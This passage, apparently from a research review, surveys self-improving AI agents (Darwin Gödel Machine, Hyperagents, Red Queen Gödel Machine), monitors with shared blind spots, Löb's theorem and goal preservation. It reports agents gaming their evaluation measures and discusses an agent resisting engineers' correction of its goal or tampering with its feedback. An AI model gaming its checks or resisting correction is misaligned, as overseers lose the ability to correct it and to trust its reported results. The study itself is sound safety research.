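Eurisko could change almost any of its own code, but Schmidhuber judged in 1987 that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted its results and removed unproductive heuristics (cited by Ren and colleagues).

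But a fixed evaluator can be wrong in the same way every time. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator that rewards a coding agent for finishing tasks but overlooks permission violations. Such an evaluator may accept an unsafe repair and keep favouring similar ones in later rounds.

Selecting agents by a fixed score does not always encourage them to exploit flaws in how they are measured. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a line of agents selected by a numeric grade. On a type of programming task outside the selection benchmark, the original agent exploited flaws in the measure in 55% of 38 test cases, while a descendant did so in 32%. The experiment doesn't identify which edits caused the decline, and the number of cases is small.

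### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is the main forerunner of systems that edit their own improvement process. It takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses testing instead of proof. It keeps an archive of coding agents, starting with just one. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, has that agent edit a copy of its own code, scores the result on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive. Because the archive doesn't keep only the current best agent, later rounds can return to an older one that turns out to be a better starting point.

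No agent in the archive can change the procedure that determines what an agent should improve. The procedure gives a language model the agent's code, the log of a task the agent attempted, its proposed solution and the test results. The model lists possible improvements, chooses one and writes it up as a request, which the agent then carries out.

The share of solved tasks rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 training tasks from Polyglot, a coding benchmark, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. These gains are now mainly of historical interest, since coding agents have improved a great deal. One variant gamed a measure instead of fixing the problem the measure was supposed to detect.

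The design assumes that the benchmark tests the skill the agent needs to edit itself. This is roughly true of coding, but an agent that learned to write better poems would not become better at editing its own code.

### How a hyperagent changes itself

To remove this assumption, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, combine two parts in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the whole program, including the meta agent. The search works as follows:

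1. The archive starts with one simple hyperagent. Its task agent calls a language model once per task. Its meta agent receives an instruction to modify any part of the code, along with the location of past results and the number of rounds left.
2. The system picks parents from the archive at random, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
3. Each parent's meta agent edits a copy of its program.
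4. The system tests the new hyperagent on a few tasks and, if it does well enough, on the rest.
5. If the new program runs, it joins the archive with its score, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The chance of choosing hyperagent $i$ as a parent is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{\text{mid}})}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its score, $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and $n_i$ is the number of working offspring it already has. Suppose $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is 0.65. A hyperagent with a score of 0.70 and four offspring has a weight of 0.12, while one with a score of 0.60 and no offspring has a weight of 0.38, so the system is three times as likely to choose the weaker one. This gives less successful versions a chance to lead somewhere, and many of the best hyperagents did descend from versions that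 had scored worse than their own parents.

The meta agent could edit the prompts, tools, memory, error handling and sequence of model calls in both parts. In the main experiments it could not change the evaluation, the tasks, the language model, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues held these fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable.

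### Scores with and without self-improvement

The November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* reports gains on Polyglot similar to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Although its system was not designed specifically for coding, the system's score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the training tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues then had the agent in each run improve at two other kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In the robot task, it writes a reward function from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward and were tested on writing a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median test scores of five runs.

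| Version | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, customised by hand for these tasks | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents, original meta agent makes every edit | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Hyperagents, full version | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.63 | 0.35 |

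The full version did reliably better than the versions without self-improvement or without an archive. Its lead over the customised Darwin Gödel Machine could be due to chance.

The zeros make the gains in paper review look larger than they are. The initial agent scored zero because the grader could not read the format of its answers, and the other versions with a median of zero probably never fixed this. About half of the papers had been accepted, so an agent that answered "accept" for every paper, in the right format, would have scored about 0.5. The gain in actual judgement is therefore closer to 0.2 than to 0.7. The language model may also have seen some of the conference decisions during training.

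### Transfer to grading mathematics

If the meta agent has become better at improving programs in general, it should also help on a task it has never worked on. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and the robot task and moved them to grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the meta agent fixed for 50 rounds and measured how much the best new task agent improved on the starting one. Liu and van der Schaar propose a similar test, which measures how well an agent learns an unfamiliar task.

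| What moved to the new task | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the meta agent. Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gain when transferred in the same way, so their earlier success had depended on the instructions people wrote for the earlier tasks.

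All of these runs started at or near zero, and the initial task agent scored that low because of its answer format. Part of the transferred skill may therefore be knowing how to connect a program to a new grader. When the meta agent could keep changing, a hyperagent with earlier experience reached 0.64 after 200 rounds and one without it reached 0.61, a difference that could be chance. Earlier experience clearly helps an agent with few rounds and a fixed meta agent, but there is little evidence that it raises the final score.

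Another run avoided the format problem by starting from an existing grader designed by people. The run raised accuracy on the full benchmark, which includes the practice tasks, from 56.1% to 60.1%. The new grader recognised many more of the partly correct and almost correct solutions, but the share of fully correct solutions it recognised fell by 6 percentage points.

### Tracking and diagnosis that nobody requested

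The meta agents wrote code to monitor their own progress without being told to. One program logged the score of every generation and compared the average of the last five with the average of the five before. Another kept notes for later generations. The notes recorded that generation 55 had judged papers with 63% accuracy but rejected too many good ones, and that generation 64 was better balanced at 61%. Two generations later, the agent accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%. According to the notes, phrases in its instructions such as "critical yet fair" had made it too lenient.

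In one case, an agent accepted 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. The meta agent had added a check to detect when one answer dominated the rest. The check flagged the problem, the meta agent corrected the instructions, and accuracy rose to 63%. In the terms used earlier, a goal-directed process wrote itself a regulatory check.

These agents had an advantage over Codex's unattended server programs because they knew where to find their scores. Their diagnoses were less certain than their notes suggest. The correction after generation 66 added rejection criteria, numerical thresholds and a rule for borderline papers all at once, so one could not tell from a better score whether the phrases blamed in the diagnosis had mattered. Zhang and colleagues attribute the successful transfer to tools such as the log and the notes, but they base this on reading the code, not on removing the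 tools one at a time.

### Letting agents choose the parents

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues also made the rule for choosing parents editable. The system started by choosing parents at random, and the newest hyperagent could change that rule. The average score across paper review and the robot task reached 0.49, compared with 0.43 when the choice stayed random and 0.53 with a human-designed rule. All these differences could be due to chance.

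In every run, the agents soon replaced random choice with a rule that balanced choosing high-scoring candidates against trying neglected ones. Some also explored more when progress stalled. The experiment shows that agents can write sensible selection rules, but not that these rules work better than the simple formula. Zhang and colleagues suspect the new rules became too complicated and too sensitive to their settings.

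Zhang and colleagues stress that all their results come from finite benchmarks with fixed tasks, language models and evaluation. The results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", which remains their long-term aim. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. They also measured progress by the number of rounds rather than the amount of computation. A later hyperagent may use more computation per round, so even a rising curve would not prove that improvement had become more efficient.

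### Systems that also change their evaluators

Some later work leaves the evaluation unchanged. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), for example, gives a hyperagent a prediction of how an edit will turn out, so that it can revise the edit before testing it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets evaluators improve alongside the agents they judge.

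One system divides its search into periods. Within each period, a frozen evaluator, such as an AI reviewer of scientific papers, scores the agents' work. The system also develops new evaluators during the period and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that people accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, the best new evaluator replaces the current one if it scores higher on those examples. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores given under different standards are not comparable.

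To avoid promoting an evaluator that was merely lucky, the system compares cautious estimates instead of raw accuracy. It uses the value that the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability, given the results so far. If one checker for the heating agent were right in 9 of 10 cases and another in 85 of 100, their cautious estimates would be about 0.64 and 0.78, so the second would win. Iacob and colleagues also show how much a replacement can lose. If $Q$ is an evaluator's true score on the fixed examples and every estimate is within $\eta$ of it, choosing the highest estimate guarantees

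$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta.$$

With errors of up to 3 percentage points, the new evaluator can be at most 6 points worse than the old one.

| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents, main experiments | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that does the task | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Code that carries out the edits | Editable | Editable | Editable |
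| Procedure that decides what to improve | Fixed | Editable | Editable |
| Rule for choosing parents | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Evaluator | Fixed | Fixed | Editable, but frozen within each period |
| Examples for testing evaluators | – | – | Fixed |
| Language model | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

The best argument for changing the evaluator comes from a run in which the paper reviewer stayed fixed. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the AI writer's validation papers, so its verdicts could no longer guide improvement. Liu and van der Schaar predicted this kind of mismatch, in which an agent outgrows its evaluation.

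Four AI reviewers accepted, on average, 40.5% of the papers from an AI writer trained with changing reviewers, compared with 21.8% from a system with a fixed reviewer. One of the four came from the system with changing reviewers, but without it the averages are still 43.7% and 25.7%. No humans reviewed the papers, so it is unclear how much better the first system's papers were.

Other gains are less certain. On a set of hard programming tasks, the new system passed 82.1% and the fixed-evaluator system 75.0%, a difference of only two tasks out of 28. In mathematics, the AI prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a prover designed by people. But one of the three graders had developed alongside the new prover. Without that grader, the AI prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed prover 4.08.

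Iacob and colleagues also used the changing evaluator to correct a bias. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator system accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Whenever a new reviewer took over in their own system, they collected the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates, but it was 80% accurate on human papers, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced. Equal acceptance rates are the right target only if the AI papers are as good as the human ones, which they did not establish.

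*VeriEvolve* (2026) presents a method for writing and revising evaluators, and compares several other systems that do this. It observes that each of them still checks a new evaluator against something external, such as a benchmark, human judgement or a formal verifier. In one system, a group of agents develops its own benchmark, but the proof checker Lean stays fixed.

An external check is useful only to the extent that it matches the real goal. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that guarantees about a substitute measure do not limit how far the true goal can drift over many rounds. Suppose engineers label 200 of the heating agent's answers as right or wrong, and the agent promotes whichever checker agrees with the most labels. When the company reissues its manuals, some of those labels become wrong. The agent would then promote a checker that approves outdated settings until someone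 relabels the answers.

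## Can an agent trust the part of itself that does the checking?

Someone can relabel the heating agent's answers only after noticing that the labels are wrong. The same difficulty arises inside the agent. If its checker can fail, the agent needs a monitor for the checker, but that monitor can fail too, and so can any monitor added to check it.

A repair cannot succeed if it depends on something the fault has disabled. If the heating agent's language model misreads dates and the agent uses that model to rewrite its date check, the new check will probably misread dates as well. An aphorism in Ashby's card index, "The fault cannot be in the part responsible for the repair," is too strong as a law, because a faulty part can sometimes repair itself. Suppose the script that edits the agent's code damages every file longer than 1,000 lines. If the script is only 200 lines long, it can still install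 a corrected version of itself, because that repair does not use the faulty function.

The aphorism works better as the design rule that faults should not be able to damage the parts needed to repair them. Designers have tried to achieve this with a small core that never changes, parts that check each other, and proof.

### A small fixed core

The regress of monitors checking monitors ends if people have verified the last monitor and the agent cannot change it. Eurisko's protected level and the fixed evaluation in *Hyperagents* served this purpose.

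Such a core can be small because testing a monitor is often easier than doing the monitor's job. The heating agent's checker has to judge any answer to any question. A short script can test it by slipping an outdated page into one practice question a day and confirming that the checker raises an alarm. The script needs no judgement, because the right result is known in advance. A timer can then confirm that the script ran. The remaining core is simple enough for an engineer to read in full.

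But the script tests the checker only on faults like the planted one. The core also cannot adapt. If the company stopped printing dates in its manuals, the script would report a broken checker every day until someone rewrote it.

### Two monitors with the same blind spot

Parts that check each other need no fixed core, but their value depends on whether they miss the same faults. Suppose the heating agent has two monitors that each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss $0.1 \times 0.1$, or 1%, of faults. If they share a blind spot, they may both miss as many as 10%. In general, when each monitor misses a share $m$ of faults and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$,

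$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

A correlation of only 0.3 raises the joint misses from 1% to 3.7%.

Adding monitors does not remove a blind spot they all share. Suppose every monitor misses the same 5% of faults, and each independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. One monitor then misses 10% of all faults, two together miss 5.3%, and ten together miss 5%.

When two monitors disagree, the agent also has to decide which one is right. Some safety systems avoid this decision by switching to a safe state. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. The heating agent could likewise pass a disputed answer to a person. These fallbacks don't help when both monitors make the same mistake, because the monitors then agree.

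### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several people write their own versions of a program without consulting each other, and the versions vote on each output. Engineers once hoped that this separation would make the versions' failures independent. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

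The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests if failures were independent. They actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed at once.

Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson do not think the specification caused these errors. One of their explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places.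 They tested only one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They had 23 combinations of agent system and model write the program in each of three languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the first tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if failures were independent. Using a different language often made no difference. Among pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated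 the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. But one program that failed 10,469 times accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and two better programs can easily outvote such a program. When two of the three shared a mistake, they outvoted the correct program. About 32% of the groups of three failed at least once, compared with 44% of single programs.

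Different language models also make similar mistakes when answering questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher when the models shared a developer or a base architecture, and when both were individually accurate. The questions may explain part of the agreement between accurate models, since some wrong answers are nearly right and better models may prefer them. Even so, an agent that replaces two weak monitors with two strong ones will miss fewer errors, but it should not expect those misses to be more independent.

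Engineers can measure shared misses by planting faults. Out of 200 planted faults, the two independent monitors in the example would both miss about 2, and the two with a shared blind spot about 10. This method becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one fault in a million gets past both monitors, engineers would have to plant about three million faults and have none get past both. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments therefore cannot justify assuming independence in life-critical software.

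Giving monitors different evidence is a more promising way to keep them from making the same mistakes than giving them different authors. A second language model that reads the same retrieved page would probably approve the same outdated setting, but a script that looks up the newest edition in the company's records could catch it.

### The Gödel machine

A valid proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including cases nobody has tested. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) explains how the Gödel machine would find such a proof before changing any part of its code.

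The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. It also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment, and its utility. The utility is typically the reward it expects over the rest of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\;s, Env\Big],$$

where $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at time $\tau$, and $T$ the end of its life. The searcher generates possible rewrites together with attempted proofs. It can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so it cannot insert a false step. Once it proves that making a rewrite now would yield more utility than leaving the code alone, it makes the rewrite.

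If the machine leaves its code alone, it can still find a better rewrite later. Suppose a rewrite would earn the heating agent 5 extra points a day but delete the proof searcher to save memory. If the axioms imply that further searching would soon lead to a rewrite worth 8 points a day, the machine cannot prove that making the first rewrite is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms, its resources and its initial method of searching for proofs.

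Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some useful rewrites may have no proof, and a real machine would miss others because their proofs take too long to find. For the heating agent, the axioms are a more immediate problem. The agent might prove that a faster sorting routine returns pages in the same order as the old one. But to prove that a new ranking rule will produce more correct answers, it would need axioms about what technicians will ask and how the company will format its manuals. If one of those axioms is false, a valid proof can support a harmful repair, so the agent has to trust its axioms instead of its monitor's judgement.

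### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Another obstacle is approving a successor that will do its own reasoning. An agent might act only after proving, in a formal system $T$, that the action is safe, and want to build a successor that follows the same rule. The original agent knows that whenever the successor acts, $T$ proves that the action is safe. To conclude that the action is safe, it must also know that what $T$ proves about safety is true.

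Löb's theorem limits what $T$ can prove about this. If $\Box P$ means "$T$ proves $P$", the theorem, which *Embedded Agency* discusses at length, is

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

In words, if $T$ can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, then $T$ can already prove $P$. Let $P$ be the false statement $0=1$. If $T$ could prove that any proof of $0=1$ would be correct, it could also prove $0=1$. A consistent system therefore cannot prove even this much about its own proofs. The agent can approve a particular action of its successor by proving in advance that it is safe, but it cannot approve the successor's reasoning in general. Approving only particular actions defeats the purpose of a successor meant to handle situations the agent has not thought about.

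Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, in a 2013 paper on agents that "tile" by approving successors of the same design. An agent can avoid the obstacle by reasoning in a stronger system than its successor does, since a stronger system can prove a weaker one trustworthy. But then each generation has to reason in a weaker system than the one before, and the chain eventually ends.

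In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares described a broader aim, called Vingean reflection, which is for an agent to be able to trust a more capable future version of itself to pursue its goals without predicting exactly what that version will do. Similarly, a traveller plans the drive to a new city but not every step on foot after arriving.

Assuming this trust without a reason leads to what *Embedded Agency* calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose the heating agent has to send a safety notice once, on a day of its choice. Today's version trusts tomorrow's version to make sure the notice goes out, so it does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, so the notice never goes out. According to *Embedded Agency*, the solutions known in 2019 covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that settle for a good enough result.

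Some people would accept a fixed level instead. In a discussion of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper*, a reader suggests that each agent require its successor to follow the same proof rule, but notes that later agents could then never improve their basic logic. A comment on Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* also favours research that assumes a fixed meta-level, as long as the agent beneath it can become very capable.

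### Trust based on probability

An agent can also give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, as *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. No quickly computable betting strategy may make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner that meets this condition learns to trust its future self. If it assumes that its future self will give a statement a probability above 80%, then in the long run its present probability under that assumption will also be at least about 80%. It can therefore rely on its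 later beliefs without working out what they will be.

This property concerns beliefs, but an agent that modifies itself also has to trust its future decisions. Demski and colleagues say that one version of an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify that other version. They study updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action it would have committed to before seeing its current observations.

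If such an agent chooses its whole policy at once, and only its outward behaviour affects its results, it has no reason to prefer modifying itself. For every policy that includes self-modification, an equally good one produces the same behaviour without it. But the agent would have to decide in advance how to respond to every possible observation.

A more realistic agent makes each choice when it arises, but then its choices may not fit together. Suppose it presses a red or green button, loses its memory of the choice, is told that this is its second try, and presses again. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other press is red with probability $q$, red earns $5q$ on average and green earns $10(1-q)$. It will press red whenever $q$ exceeds two thirds, although two green presses would earn twice as much as two red ones.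 Such an agent might gain from modifying itself.

Demski and colleagues prove that the second agent would not prefer to modify itself either, assuming it faces no such coordination problems. They also limit each modification to one response to one observation. Their most demanding assumption is that the agent knows how good its future choice will be before knowing what the choice is, which they compare to knowing the value of a chess move before finding it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this last assumption. If the agent's estimate is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, no modification can look more than $\varepsilon$ better than leaving itself alone, but the error still has to shrink as the agent learns.

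Demski and colleagues present their theorems as preliminary sketches. Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine approve changes by testing, so they do not need the theorems. The theory matters to anyone who hopes to replace those tests with a guarantee.

### When an agent keeps its goal

An agent with a reliable checker could still replace the goal the checker serves. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent agents will protect their goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the agent share it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this argument holds.

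One example is a chess program that receives a reward for winning. A bug in its text interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future.

The heating agent might similarly be able to replace its scoring rule with one that awards 10 points a day whatever it answers. Suppose it now gives 7 correct answers a day, worth a point each, but would give only 2 if its answers no longer affected its score. The table shows how three kinds of agent would evaluate the next ten days.

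| How the agent evaluates the change | Keep the rule | Replace the rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the new rule ("hedonistic") | 70 | 100 | Replace |
| By the present rule, ignoring the change in its behaviour ("ignorant") | 70 | 70 | Either |
| By the present rule, including the change in its behaviour ("realistic") | 70 | 20 | Keep |

The realistic agent gives an action $a_t$ the value

$$Q_t(a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_t + \gamma\,V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\big].$$

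Here $u_t$ is the agent's present utility function, $\gamma$ discounts later results, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy the agent will follow after any modification. The subscript on $V_t$ means that the agent also judges those later results by $u_t$.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent starts with the best policy by this measure, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal for the original goal in the situations it actually reaches. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had covered an agent that modifies itself only when the change is strictly better. The newer theorem holds even if the agent chooses arbitrarily between equally good options.

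The proof assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goal and knows how each modification will affect its behaviour. A real agent has to predict those effects, and a faulty monitor can make its predictions wrong. The agent might then adopt a harmful change even though it judges the change by the right standard.

The same mechanism preserves bad goals. If engineers made a mistake in the scoring rule, a realistic agent would resist their attempts to correct it. An agent meant to learn its goal gradually might make its current version of the goal permanent and stop learning. It might also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers the reward it expects.

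The theorem does not cover an agent that keeps its utility function but alters what it observes. For example, the chess program could change the software that reports the score, and the heating agent could block complaints.

### Learning from feedback that may be wrong

Even if an agent never tampers with its feedback, the feedback may be unreliable. *Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether a learner can detect unreliable feedback from changes in its own behaviour, without being told which rewards are wrong.

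Their system adds a monitor, a trust estimator and a regulator to an ordinary learner. The monitor tracks how much the policy changes over the last 50 updates, whether it keeps favouring the same actions, and how much its uncertainty varies. Every 1,000 steps, the trust estimator fits two clusters to these measurements. It gives each experience a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the experience belongs to the more stable cluster. The regulator then scales the learning step by this weight:

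$$\Delta\theta = w\,\Delta\theta_{\text{usual}}.$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the learner's parameters, and $\Delta\theta_{\text{usual}}$ is the change an ordinary learner would make after the same experience. An experience with a weight of 0.2 changes the learner a fifth as much as it would with full trust. The weights can rise again, so an early misjudgement need not be permanent.

The main experiments trained a simulated running robot. When random values replaced 30% of the rewards in the middle of training, average trust fell, levelled off, and recovered once the rewards were correct again. It also recovered after an early period in which every reward had the wrong sign. When the researchers added noise that averaged zero, trust settled at a moderate to high level.

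The effect on performance is less clear. With 30% of rewards replaced, the ordinary learner averaged 805 over five runs and the new system averaged 854, a difference that could easily be chance. The worst score rose from 383 to 634. A simpler version that monitored only changes in the policy had a lower average than the new system, 837, but a higher worst score, 711. The additional measurements therefore did not clearly help.

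This test was also milder than the phrase "misleading feedback" suggests. If every reward has the same chance of being replaced by a random value, the average reward is still 70% of the true one plus a constant, so the best behaviour stays the best. A harder test corrupted rewards only in certain states, which can distort the comparison between states. The average score in that test rose from 1,054 to 1,914, which is the strongest result in the study, though it comes from a single simulated robot.

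A separate experiment used the monitoring without the regulator. A network learned to classify digits, but for the first 6,000 of 20,000 steps, every 3 was labeled as an 8 and every 5 as a 6. After the labels were corrected, the network's accuracy reached about 98%, while the measured uncertainty of its predictions stayed low. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as lasting damage that accuracy does not reveal. However, networks normally become more confident as they learn, and all the wrong labels came at the start, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of bad labels from that of ordinary training.

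Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the method would work against someone who adapts to it, or that a learner's internal signals always contain information about reliability. Those signals may contain none when errors are consistent. Suppose the heating agent learns a boiler's normal pressure from a technician whose gauge always reads 0.2 bar too high. A boiler running at 1.3 bar produces the same readings as one running at 1.5 bar with an accurate gauge. The agent's estimate settles just as smoothly in both cases, so it will trust the readings equally. No calculation based on those readings alone can distinguish the two cases, but comparing them with readings from a second gauge can.
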